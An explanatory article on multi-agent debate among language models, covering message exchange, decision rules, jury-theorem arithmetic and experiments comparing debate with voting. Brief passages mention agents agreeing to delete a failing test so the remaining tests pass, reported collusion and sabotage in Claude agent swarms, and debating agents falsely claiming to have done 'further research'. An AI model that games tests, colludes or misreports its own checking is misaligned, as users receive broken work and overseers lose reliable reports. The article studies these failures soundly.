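# How language-model agents discuss their way to a joint answer, and whether their agreement can be trusted

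## How agents exchange messages and reach a joint output

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Since 2023, researchers and companies have been combining several language models, or copies of the same one, into groups whose members exchange messages and settle on a single output, such as an exam answer, a piece of software or a mathematical proof. In the best-known procedure, multi-agent debate, the members answer a question separately, read each other's answers and revise their own. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies of this procedure, 14 from 2023 and 70 from 2025, even though the search ended in July 2025.

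Some groups of agents are now very large. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how one group found a solution to a famous problem about the motion of fluids. The group had about 10,000 agents running at once, and the effort took 2.7 million messages. People commonly trust a conclusion more when several people have reached it together. Whether a group of language models deserves the same extra trust depends on the messages its agents exchange and on how the group arrives at its output.

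### Agents, messages and rounds

An agent is a language model running with its own instructions and its own context, which is all the text the model is given as input. Many agents can also use tools. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an article by engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model writes a request, such as a web search, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. All the agents in a debate can run on the same model, as they did in about four fifths of the debate systems that Motger and colleagues examined. Such agents still give different answers because their instructions may differ and a model usually picks its tokens partly at random.

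A message is text that the surrounding software copies from one agent's output into another agent's context. In 86% of the systems in the review, the software copies the text word for word, and in 95% an agent keeps no memory from before the current debate. Messages are an agent's only source of information about the other agents. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent to a computer in a network, which holds only local information and receives information about the rest of the system from other machines.

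Suppose agent A calculates that a train arrives at 14:10, and agent B calculates 15:10. The software then gives B a new prompt containing the question, B's first answer, A's answer and reasoning, and a request to think again. B now answers 14:10. B's output changed after it received more text, but the model itself did not change, even though people would ordinarily say that A persuaded B. The final answer doesn't show why B switched. A's reasoning may have exposed a time-zone mistake, 14:10 may have become a more likely continuation once it was in the prompt, or the request to think again may have been enough by itself.

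A round is one cycle in which each agent reads the others' latest messages and replies. Agents may all reply at once, having read the same earlier messages, or take turns, in which case the first to speak can sway later speakers towards its answer. Designers use the two schemes about equally often, and Motger and colleagues complain that few experiments control the speaking order. Memory length also matters. If agents see only the last two turns, as in one experiment described below, then by the fourth turn they can no longer see a good argument from the first unless one of them has repeated it.

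### Four arrangements

In a debate among equals, no agent has authority over another. For example, three agents might answer a medical exam question with A, A and C. Each then reads the other two agents' answers and reasons and writes a new answer. After a round or two, all three may answer A. In 72% of the systems in the review, every agent reads what every other agent writes.

In a chain of assigned roles, each agent works from the previous agent's output. For example, a planner writes the specification for a booking page, an engineer writes code to match it, and a reviewer lists the code's faults. Agreement means that the reviewer accepts the engineer's code. This arrangement takes little compute because each agent reads little, but an early mistake can carry through to the final output. If the planner forgot about time zones, the engineer and the reviewer can both do their jobs correctly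 and still produce a page that doesn't account for them.

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, hands the parts to other agents (its subagents) and combines their results. Anthropic built the Research feature of its Claude models this way. When asked to find the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500 share index, the lead agent split the job among subagents that searched in parallel. The system found the answers, whereas a single agent searching one step at a time failed to find them. The subagents could not coordinate with each other, so they depended heavily on the lead agent's instructions. When it told them only to research "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. In such a system, one agent writes the joint output by combining what the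 subagents send back, and the subagents may not have agreed on any of it.

In a shared forum, agents post messages where the others can read them. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) traces the idea to the "blackboard" programs of around 1980. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weak one, and shared their findings on a forum. Each method was scored by the share of the performance gap between the two models that it closed. Two human researchers had reached 23% in seven days, and the nine copies reached 97% after five further days. Each copy had started from a different vague suggestion. Without those suggestions, the copies quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress as a result, though they still reached almost three times the human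 score.

Working products mix these arrangements. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code offers both subagents, which return a result to the agent that called them, and teams, whose members message each other directly and share a task list. According to Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, named agents in the coding tool Antigravity coordinate on a message board while a verifier checks their work.

### From several answers to one output

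When the exchange ends, the system needs a rule for turning what the agents have written into one output. Majority voting is the most common rule. Motger and colleagues found it in 46% of the systems with an explicit rule, and consensus, where all agents give the same answer, in 21%. In 39% of all systems, a judge, usually another language model, makes the final decision.

The output can depend on the rule used to combine the agents' answers. Suppose five agents estimate how many chairs a room will hold. Three answer 24, each with a stated confidence of 50%, and two answer 36, each with a stated confidence of 90%. A majority vote gives 24, while a vote weighted by stated confidence gives 36.

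| Rule | What happens with these five answers |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 24 wins by three votes to two |
| Two-thirds majority | No output yet, since 24 has only 60%; another round follows |
| Unanimity | No output yet; another round follows |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 36 wins, by 1.8 to 1.5 |
| Judge | The judge reads the arguments and may pick either |
| Leader | The leader's own answer stands, whatever the others think |

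A majority vote may work better or worse than a vote weighted by confidence, depending on how many of the agents are effectively independent and whether agents are more often right when they state more confidence.

Agents that must all agree might never stop debating, so designers limit the number of rounds and add a fallback rule for when the limit is reached. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, requires unanimity but falls back on a two-thirds majority. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) also includes a unanimity rule, with a simple majority as the fallback. A "consensus" system may therefore output an answer that some agents voted against.

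In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) ran debates among three agents on Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, and changed only the decision rule. On a set of long murder mysteries, systems that voted averaged 54.8% and systems that sought consensus averaged 28.4%, slightly below a single agent reasoning step by step. On a set of hard exam questions, consensus did better, with 36.0% against 31.1% for voting. The researchers suggest that voting preserves several lines of reasoning, while consensus makes agents check a claim repeatedly before accepting it. That is plausible, but the rule also changed the length of the conversation. Voting began only after the third turn, while groups seeking consensus stopped after 1.4 rounds on average. On another reasoning test, the two types of rule scored almost the same. The failure of approval voting, in which an agent may endorse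 as many answers as it likes, is easier to interpret. It produced no decision in 59% of cases, often because the agents approved every answer.

### What a vote achieves without any discussion

Voting can improve accuracy even if the agents never exchange a word. Take three agents that are each right 60% of the time and whose errors are independent, so that one agent's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

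0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

With five agents, the chances of five, four and three right answers add up in the same way:

0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.078 + 0.259 + 0.346 ≈ 0.683

If each agent choosing between two answers is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time with three agents, 68.3% with five, about 75% with eleven, and about 98% with 101. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result, now known as the jury theorem, in 1785.

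The theorem also implies that voting lowers accuracy when each agent is wrong more often than right. If each agent is right only 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority vote is right 35.2% of the time with three agents and 31.7% with five. The theorem also assumes that agents make errors independently, which is a strong assumption for agents that run on the same model. If agents that are each right 60% of the time all fail on the same questions, a vote among any number of them is still right only 60% of the time.

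### What to compare a group with

When a group of agents outperforms one agent, the experimenter still has to find out why, because the group also makes more model calls. Three agents that answer once and then debate for two rounds call the model nine times. If nine independent answers each had a 60% chance of being correct, a majority vote among them would be correct 73.3% of the time. A debate that raises accuracy from 60% to 70% is therefore more accurate than one agent but less accurate than a vote among independent answers that uses the same number of calls. The debate also uses more tokens per call, since an agent that has to read the other agents' arguments processes more text than one that reads only the question.

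Anthropic reports that its multi-agent research system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test, but also that single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. On a public test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. Some of the 90.2% gain therefore comes from using more tokens, though the comparison with a single agent doesn't show how much. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) replies that one agent could not have used so many tokens productively in a single context, so dividing the work is what makes the extra tokens useful. Comparing single-agent and multi-agent systems at equal token use would test this.

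A mixed team should also be compared with its best member, the single agent with the highest accuracy on the whole task. If three agents are right 60%, 60% and 75% of the time, again with independent errors, a majority vote among them is right 72% of the time. That is better than the team's average of 65% but worse than the strongest agent alone. A majority vote over three attempts by the strongest agent would be right 84% of the time, if those attempts were independent.

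The upper limit is the score of a perfect selector, an imaginary judge that picks a right answer whenever any member gave one. In this team all three agents are wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 4% of questions, so the perfect selector would score 96%. The gap between 72% and 96% is the share of questions on which a member gave the right answer but the team did not choose it. Nobody can build such a judge, and the measure rewards guessing, since three agents choosing at random among four options will include the right one 58% of the time.

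### Three meanings of "reliable"

The comparisons so far measure reliability by how often the group is right. But a user who sees only the output of a single debate wants to know whether the agents' agreement is a sign that this particular answer is right.

Discussion can increase agreement without improving accuracy. If three independent agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, they agree unanimously on 28% of questions, and their unanimous answers are right 77% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority is right only 60% of the time, no better than a single agent. If the agents then discuss their answers and the odd one out always gives in to the other two, the group's accuracy stays at 64.8%, but every debate ends in unanimity. Unanimity then no longer distinguishes the safer answers from the doubtful ones, so a user who had learned to rely on it would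 be worse off than without the discussion.

Some answers can be checked from outside the group. OpenAI had the fluid-motion proof translated into Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of an argument. After that, confidence in the proof no longer depended on how many of the 10,000 agents had been convinced.

The remaining sense of "reliable" concerns the agents' goals. A group can answer every question accurately and still agree on a goal that its user would reject. For example, an engineer agent and a reviewer agent might agree to delete a test that their program keeps failing. The remaining tests would pass, but the user would have a broken program. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion, sabotage and more ordinary coordination failures in experiments on swarms of Claude agents.

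## The first multi-agent debate experiments

In May 2023, two research groups independently proposed having language models debate each other. Yilun Du and colleagues at MIT and Google described a debate among equals in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues gave two agents opposite roles and had a third judge between them. Both groups expected agents to correct each other's mistakes, but Du's group thought comparing answers was enough, while Liang's group thought one agent needed instructions to object.

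### Du's procedure

Du, Li and colleagues (2024) published a fuller version of their paper under the same title, and the scores below come from it. All the agents in a debate run on the same model, and each reads the others' full answers and reasoning before it revises its own. If the agents still disagree after the last round, the majority answer becomes the final answer.

For school maths problems, the revision prompt shows the agent the other solutions, tells it to use them "as additional information", and repeats the problem. It doesn't tell the agent to look for errors, defend its own answer or agree. The prompt for exam questions also tells the agent to examine its own solution and the others'.

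Most of the experiments used three agents and two rounds, because longer debates cost too much. Du's group counts the independent answers as the first round, so two rounds consist of three answers and three revisions, or six model calls. Many later researchers copied the main features of this design. Motger and colleagues conclude that they did so by convention, not because anyone had systematically compared the alternatives.

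### From two wrong answers to a right one

In one debate that Du and colleagues print in full, two agents work out 23 + 19 × 22 + 22 − 7 × 9. The correct result is 400.

Agent 1 did the multiplications correctly and reduced the problem to 23 + 418 + 22 − 63, but gave the total as 460. Agent 2 subtracted 63 from 22 to get −41, but then added 23, 418, −41 and 22, counting the 22 twice, and got 422.

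Each agent then received the other's working. Agent 1 replied that the other agent had wrongly subtracted 63 from 22, redid the sum and got 400. Agent 2 worked from left to right, reaching 441, 463 and then 400. A vote on the first answers could not have produced 400, because neither agent had given it.

Agent 1's criticism was mistaken, however. Subtracting 63 from 22 does no harm if the 22 isn't used again. Agent 1 also corrected its own error without mentioning it. Both agents reached the right answer by redoing the sum, and they might have done so if the software had just asked each of them to recalculate. One debate can't show whether the discussion helped, so the comparisons with other methods matter.

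### Scores on six tasks

Du's group ran the main experiments on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They compared debate with a single answer, a majority vote among independent answers, and "reflection", in which one agent checks its own answer once. All figures are percentages except for the task of choosing a strong chess move, where they give the advantage a chess program assigned to the agents' moves.

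| Task | One agent | Reflection | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with six numbers | 67.0 | 72.1 | 75.0 | 81.8 |
| School maths problems | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Choosing a strong chess move | 91.4 | 102.1 | 105.2 | 122.9 |
| Biographies of computer scientists | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 63.9 | 57.7 | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| Naming a legal chess move | 29.3 | 38.8 | 36.0 | 45.2 |

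The biographies have no voting score because there is no obvious way to take a majority vote among pieces of prose. To mark them, the researchers had ChatGPT compare each biography with facts from Wikipedia. When they checked 100 of its judgements by hand, 93 were right.

Debate came first on every task, but several of the tests were small. It beat voting by four problems on the school maths test, which had only 100. On two further sets of school problems it led by five and eight points, which makes luck a less likely explanation. With GPT-4, a stronger model, debate beat voting by 88% to 84% on exam questions and by 56% to 45% on harder maths. These older scores come from models that failed about a quarter of school maths problems, so they can't show how much debate would add to a model that rarely fails them.

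The comparison with voting depends on how many answers go into the vote. In the 2023 version of the paper, voting scored only 69.0% on arithmetic, and the three factual tasks had no voting score. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) points out that this early baseline used three responses, and reports that debate did significantly worse than voting when both used the same number of responses. The published version uses six answers per vote, to match the six model calls in a debate. Du's group also compared a debate among ten agents with a vote among 50. Debate won by four points on each of three tasks, including arithmetic, where it scored 96% against 92%. The two groups' results conflict, so later researchers had to compare debate and voting more thoroughly, using equal compute.

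Comparing debate with reflection tests more directly whether reading other agents' answers helps, because reflection also gives each agent a second try. When Du's group had several agents reflect separately and then vote, the agents scored 76.0% on arithmetic and 65.0% on exam questions, against 81.8% and 71.1% for debate. On the exam questions, though, reflecting agents wrote very little in their second replies. By the paper's token counts, an agent wrote about 92 tokens when it answered once and about 97 when it answered and then reflected, so its second reply was about five tokens long, barely enough to repeat the chosen letter. Debating agents wrote about 84 tokens per revision. On arithmetic the second replies were closer in length, at about 75 tokens for reflection and 87 for debate. Debate's lead of almost six points on arithmetic is therefore better evidence that reading other agents'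 answers helps than its similar lead on exam questions.

### Why exchange should help

Du and colleagues compare a debate to solving an exam problem in two ways. If both methods give the same area for a triangle, the student has more reason to trust the result. If the results differ, at least one is wrong, and comparing the steps may reveal the mistake. For this to work with language models, their errors must differ between attempts, and an agent must be able to recognise sound reasoning even if it failed to produce it.

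The agents' errors often differed. When asked where the computer scientist Tomas Lozano-Perez was born, one agent answered Spain and another answered Cuba. Du's group found that agents tended to give different answers when the model was uncertain, and quickly changed them during a debate. When many copies of the model gave the same answer, it was hard to persuade any of them to change it. The researchers suggest using "ease of persuasion" to measure a model's confidence, since agents claimed high confidence in every answer when asked directly.

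Sometimes, though, the agents made the same error. In one printed debate, they had to count the socks and dishes that two people own. The right total is 180, but both agents left out 60 items and answered 120. They then confirmed each other's answer for two more rounds. Discussion was unlikely to help here, because neither agent's message contradicted the other's.

To test whether the reasoning in the messages matters, Du's group ran debates in which agents saw only each other's final answers. Accuracy fell from 81.8% to 77.5% on arithmetic, from 85.0% to 81.6% on school maths, and from 71.1% to 63.0% on exam questions, where debate without reasons was no more accurate than a single agent. This is good evidence that agents use the reasoning they read, but weaker evidence that they can tell good reasoning from bad, since an explanation may also make a wrong answer more persuasive. To test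 whether they can, the group would have had to show agents equally detailed arguments for wrong answers. The researchers conceded in MIT News' *Multi-AI collaboration helps reasoning and factual accuracy in large language models* that the models' ability to criticise might be less refined than they would like.

Agents' statements about their own checking can't be relied on either. After both agents in the birthplace debate had settled on Cuba, each wrote that it could confirm this after "further research", but they had done no research and had only each other's messages.

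### Opposing debaters and a judge

Liang and colleagues started from a problem with reflection that they call "degeneration of thought". They argue that once a model has become confident in an answer, it can't produce new ideas by reviewing its own work, even if the answer is wrong. To support this, they had agents either debate or reflect for five rounds and marked by hand whether each step contradicted the one before. Reflecting agents seldom contradicted themselves. Debaters contradicted each other far more, partly because the prompt instructs one of them to disagree.

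In their system, an "affirmative" agent answers first. A "negative" agent, whose prompt states that it disagrees, then gives its reasons and its own answer. After each round, a judge running on the same model ends the debate if it decides that the agents have produced a correct solution. Otherwise the debate continues for up to three rounds, after which the judge has to extract an answer from the transcript.

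One of their questions concerns Alice, who walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and down again at 3. What is her average speed? The affirmative agent averaged the two speeds and answered 2. The negative agent objected that the problem doesn't give the distance. In fact the distance makes no difference, but the objection led the debaters to write it as *d* and calculate the total distance divided by the total time:

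2*d* ÷ (*d* + *d*/3) = 1.5 metres per second

The judge accepted 1.5, the correct answer. As in the arithmetic debate, a partly mistaken criticism led to a correct new calculation.

Liang's group tested debate on 200 questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. GPT-3.5 got 26.0% right alone, 27.5% with reflection, 29.5% with a majority vote and 37.0% with debate, while GPT-4 alone got 51.0%. The group also tested translation of Chinese sentences that are easy to translate too literally, such as one about "eating up" an enemy division. For sentences with an ambiguous word, professional translators rated GPT-3.5 with debate at 3.78 out of 5, above GPT-3.5 with reflection (3.43) and GPT-4 alone (3.41).

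These tasks suit the method unusually well. An agent told to reject the first answer that comes to mind has an advantage when that answer is usually wrong. On ordinary questions, the same instruction can make an agent argue against a correct answer. When Du's group ran Liang's method on their own tasks, it scored 51.5% on arithmetic, 61.0% on school maths and 46.0% on exam questions, well below a single agent each time. Du's group had a rival method and may not have implemented Liang's at its best, and Liang's group reports a small gain on school maths, from 70.2% to 73.8%. Still, the results on trick questions don't establish that opposition helps in general.

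The two groups also got different results when they added debaters or rounds. In Du's arithmetic tests, accuracy rose with more of either. In Liang's translation tests, the human rating fell from 3.69 with two debaters to 3.49 with four, and forcing a debate to continue after the first round made the translations worse. Liang and colleagues think that the debaters lost track of each other's views as the text grew longer, and that the judge had more trouble extracting an answer.

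The judge may introduce errors. When GPT-4 judged debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, it chose GPT-4's translation more often, whichever side GPT-4 was on. Liang and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards the judge's own model. But GPT-4 was also the better translator, and they didn't test GPT-3.5 as the judge of debates between the two models, so GPT-4 may have been choosing the better translations.

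### Agents that agree too easily

Du and colleagues describe their agents as "agreeable", and one failed debate in their paper shows how this can lead to a wrong answer. In the math problem the agents were given, Courtney reports an audience of 48, which overstates the true number by 20%. Agent 1 correctly divided 48 by 1.2 and got 40. Agent 2 took 20% off 48 and got 38.4, which it rounded to 38. In the next round, Agent 1 wrote that Agent 2's answer was incorrect, but then used Agent 2's method and changed its own answer to 38, so the debate ended in unanimous agreement on the wrong number.

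The researchers suspected that agreeableness comes from training on human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its later behaviour. They compared a Llama model trained this way with one that was not. On exam questions, consensus after debate was 100% with the feedback-trained model and 74.3% with the other. Debate with the feedback-trained model was right only 47.7% of the time, so its agents must have agreed on a wrong answer to about half the questions.

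Small changes to the prompt affected how quickly agents agreed. One version asked for an updated answer "based off the opinion of other agents", and another told agents to use those opinions "as additional advice". After three rounds on school maths problems, consensus among GPT-3.5 agents was 96.1% with the first wording and 92.3% with the second. With the second wording, agents agreed more slowly but their final answers were more accurate.

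Liang's group varied the pressure to agree more widely, from a prompt that required full consensus on every point to one that forbade any agreement. Translations were best with a moderate prompt, which told the debaters they need not fully agree because the aim was to find the correct answer. The researchers suspect that agents told to disagree about everything end up trying to win. *Should we be going MAD?* (2023) found that Liang's design improved by about 15% on medical licensing questions when the prompt told agents how often to agree, and went on to use a setting of 90%. Du's agents did better when the prompt made them slower to give way, and Liang's did better when it allowed them to concede, so the best instruction probably depends on how readily the agents already agree.

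At least some models now change their answers less readily than models did in 2023. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a small model trained to reason at length before answering changed its answers 2.2% to 6.1% of the time, compared with 42% to 90% for models of similar size without that training.

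## Debate compared with voting at equal cost

Early comparisons of debate and voting conflicted. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) splits debate into its parts to find where its gains come from. Agents can take a majority vote before and after they exchange messages. The gap in performance between a single agent and the first vote measures the effect of having several answers, and the gap between the two votes measures the effect of discussion.

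### The vote before the discussion

Choi's group ran five agents on the same small model, either Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba or Llama 3.1 8B from Meta. The seven sets of questions covered arithmetic, school maths, medicine, formal logic, plausible continuations of a text, common sense, and judging which of two texts is more helpful or less harmful. In the main version of the debate, every agent read every other agent's full response. In a sparse version each agent read only some of the others, and in a centralised version one agent combined the responses in each round. These are the average scores, in per cent:

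| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Sparse debate, two rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Centralised debate, two rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |

With Llama, taking a vote among five agents instead of using one raised the score by about ten points, and two rounds of discussion then lowered it by three. The debate scored lower than the vote even though it used fifteen answers and the vote used five. Choi and colleagues conclude that the initial vote explains most of the gain that earlier researchers credited to debate.

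Voting's higher average with Qwen came entirely from the two maths tasks, where it scored 99.0% and 94.0% against 76.0% and 88.7% for two-round debate. On the other five tasks, debate averaged slightly higher, at 70.3% to 69.1%. With stronger models, the two methods were almost level. Three GPT-4 agents scored 99.7% on arithmetic with a vote and 98.7% after one round of debate, and on common-sense questions debate scored 87.9% and voting 87.2%.

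Part of the earlier disagreement may come from the software that finds the final answer in an agent's text. Choi's group told agents to put their answers in curly brackets, and voting then beat debate on school maths by 94.0% to 88.7%. When the researchers extracted answers by Du's method, debate won by 75.3% to 67.0%, because the software marked many correct answers as wrong. Debating agents may have copied each other's formatting, which would have made their answers easier to find.

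### Why the expected belief stays the same

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple model in which an agent has a weight for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. An agent with a weight of 2 on the right answer and 1 on a wrong one is right two thirds of the time. The right answer's share of the weight is the agent's "belief" in that answer. Whenever the agent reads a peer's answer, it adds 1 to that answer's weight.

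Suppose the agent reads the answer of one peer with the same weights. The peer is right with a probability of 2/3, in which case the agent's weights become 3 and 1 and its belief rises to 3/4. The peer is wrong with a probability of 1/3, in which case the weights become 2 and 2 and the belief falls to 2/4. The expected belief after reading the message is:

(2/3)(3/4) + (1/3)(2/4) = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3

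This is exactly the belief the agent started with. The same holds for any weights and any number of similar peers. Let *p* be the agent's belief and *W* its total weight, so that the right answer has a weight of *pW*. If the agent reads *n* answers from peers with the same belief, the expected number of right ones is *np*. The new expected belief is:

(*pW* + *np*) ÷ (*W* + *n*) = *p*(*W* + *n*) ÷ (*W* + *n*) = *p*

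A quantity is a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value, as with a gambler's money over a series of fair bets. In a single debate, the belief can rise or fall a long way. Across many debates the rises and falls cancel out, so the agents can come to agree without being right more often.

In this model, discussion can make the final vote slightly worse. With three agents, each with weights of 2 and 1, a vote on their first answers is right 74.1% of the time. If each agent then counts all three answers, including its own, and answers again, it is still right two thirds of the time on average, but a vote on the second answers is right only 72.4% of the time. The vote gets worse because all three agents have updated on the same small sample, which makes them more likely to be wrong together.

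To test the model, Choi's group tracked the share of agents that were right after each round. On most tasks it barely changed. In the text-continuation task, for example, 79.0% of Qwen agents were right after the first round and 78.7% after the fifth. In formal logic, however, the share fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. A larger drop occurred in arithmetic during the first round itself. Qwen agents working alone solved 81.4% of the problems, but only 54.0% were right after one round of debate. The model predicts no change, so it leaves out something in the first exchange that did harm. One possible cause is the limit of 512 tokens per reply, which may have cut off agents that were discussing several solutions.

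The case for voting also rests on an idealised assumption that agents' errors are independent. Choi and colleagues make this assumption, as the jury theorem does. They prove that a large enough vote is almost always right if the right answer is the one each agent is most likely to give, even when each gives it less than half the time. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) compares the assumption with real groups of models acting as judges. On many questions nearly all the judges were right or nearly all were wrong, and the majority's error rate stayed level as the group grew.

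### Differences that could break the result

The martingale result requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This condition holds if identical agents all read each other. It can fail if each agent reads only some of the others, because the agents then see different answers and their beliefs diverge. It also fails if some agents are better than others.

A better peer doesn't necessarily help the group, though. Suppose the agent with weights of 2 and 1 reads an answer from a peer that is right 90% of the time. Its expected belief rises from 0.667 to 0.725. But the better agent also reads the weaker one's answer, and its expected belief falls from 0.9 to 0.842 if its total weight is also 3. The average of the two stays at 0.783. Choi and colleagues prove that the average expected belief stays the same in any group where all agents read each other and have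 the same total weight.

Discussion can raise the average only if right answers have more influence than wrong ones. If the first agent added 2 for a right answer, perhaps because the reasoning behind it was more convincing, and only 1 for a wrong one, its expected belief after reading a similar peer would rise from 0.667 to 0.7. This cannot happen in the model, because its agents only count answers. Real agents also read reasons, and experiments are needed to find out whether those reasons make right answers more influential.

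Choi's group measured how much such a bias could help. In one version of the debate, software with access to the right answers froze an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. Qwen's average after five rounds rose by about 12 points to 82.9%, although this rule also preserves lucky guesses and no real system could apply it. The group also tested two usable rules, which used the majority answer in place of the correct one. An agent either kept its answer if it matched the majority or adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both rules raised two-round debates to about 76.3%, just short of the 76.9% that the agents had reached by voting without discussion.

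### Nine answers against nine answers

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared debate with voting, using nine answers from the same model for each. In the debates, three agents answered and then revised their answers twice. The vote used nine independent answers. The tasks were arithmetic, school maths, exam questions and common-sense questions. Most of the 23 models tested were small, because strong models make too few mistakes on these tasks for debate to correct. Average accuracy was 80.4% for one agent, 84.4% for debate and 84.8% for voting. Debate and voting differed clearly only on common-sense questions, where voting scored 80.6% and debate 78.3%.

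Debate and voting generated almost the same number of tokens, but debate took 1.6 times as long and processed 3.4 times as many tokens when those the models read are included. Voting could have used about thirty answers instead of nine for the same total number of tokens. Debate at first scored 1.8 points below voting because long debates exceeded the context available to some models. After the researchers fixed this error in the set-up, the two methods were level.

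Ferreira's group also tested whether discussion is more useful when the agents differ. They formed 80 teams of three different models. Discussion overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities in these mixed teams, compared with 42.9% in teams running on a single model. Even so, a vote among nine answers from the same three models scored slightly higher than the mixed teams did after discussion (89.4% compared with 88.4%), and it used fewer tokens in total.

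Giving copies of one model different personalities worked less well. In Ferreira's tests, three nearly identical personas lowered debate accuracy on school maths by 4.3 points, and more varied personas recovered only part of the loss. In tests by Choi's group, a team with roles such as doctor and psychologist did better in medicine with two rounds of debate (84.2%) than with a vote (82.4%). On school maths, though, a team that included a mathematician and a lawyer scored 80.3% with debate and 93.7% with a vote. A persona changes an agent's instructions but doesn't give it knowledge that the other copies lack.

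### When debate helps on a single question

An average can hide questions on which debate is much better or worse than voting. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, looked for signs they could use to decide in advance which questions to debate. Each method could generate at most 960 tokens per question. A single agent could use all of them for one answer, and a vote split them among three answers. In the debate, two agents each wrote an answer, a rebuttal and a closing statement before a moderator decided.

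| Model and task | One answer | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, questions that combine several facts | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B, the same questions | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B, school maths | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

Debate was the best method in only one of the four cases, and that result is weaker than it looks because the methods had the same token limit but did not use the same number of tokens. On the questions that combine several facts, a vote typically generated 26 to 117 tokens and a debate 422 to 518. However, the limit may have hurt debate on school maths, since each debater had only 192 tokens for its first answer.

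Debate compared better with voting when all three votes differed. On the questions that combine several facts, this happened in 74 cases with Llama. Debate corrected the voted answer in 16 of these and made a correct answer wrong in 2. When at least two votes agreed, debate corrected 31 answers and made 35 correct ones wrong. Using debate only when all three votes differed would therefore have avoided most of the harm, but it would also have missed most of the corrections.

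In Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi's table for Llama, 17 of the 47 helpful debates (36%) followed a unanimous but wrong vote. They report the share as 66%, but the table reaches that figure only when two-to-one votes are included. Even the lower share is a practical problem, because a system that debates only when votes differ will never reconsider a unanimous mistake. Holding a debate only when all three votes differed raised accuracy over the best single method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, but both gains could be due to chance.

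### A theory in which discussion helps

At the same conference as Choi's group, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) presented a proof that debate is more accurate than the initial vote (*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*). They model how agents interpret a question, and call each interpretation a latent concept. In the audience problem described earlier, for example, the two agents interpreted "overstates by 20%" differently.

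In their model, an agent compares how probable each message would be under each interpretation. Suppose an agent starts out evenly divided between a right and a wrong interpretation and reads three messages. Two of them are 1.2 times as probable under the wrong interpretation. The third contains a clear argument that is three times as probable under the right one. The odds in favour of the right interpretation become:

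3 ÷ (1.2 × 1.2) ≈ 2.1 to 1

The agent now gives the right interpretation a probability of about 68%, although two of the three messages pointed the other way. A majority vote among the three would have been wrong, so one good argument could lead an agent to the right answer even when most messages oppose it.

The proof assumes that the right interpretation fits the question better than any other and leads to right answers more often. It also assumes that no agent rules out this interpretation from the start, and that the agents' responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed. Finally, at least one of the first responses must be more probable under the right interpretation than under any other. Later researchers call such a response a correct seed.

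The independence assumption is hard to defend after the first round, when all the agents have read the same messages. Hu, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if agents copy each other. A seed also doesn't guarantee success on a particular question. If the two misleading messages in the example were each twice as probable under the wrong interpretation, the odds would be 3 to 4 and the agent would lean towards the wrong answer. The audience problem also had a seed, because one agent began with the right method but later gave it up.

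The two theories differ in how much information a message carries. In Choi's model, a peer's answer is another sample from a belief the reader already shares, so it adds nothing new about the truth, and a wrong answer moves the reader as far as a right one. In the model of Hu, Tan and colleagues, a message is evidence whose influence depends on how well it fits each interpretation, and the seed assumption ensures that at least one message favours the correct interpretation. Both theorems can hold because they describe different agents. Which one applies in practice again depends on whether agents can recognise a good argument. Choi's agents read each other's full responses, which often included correct solutions, and still did not become more accurate on average.

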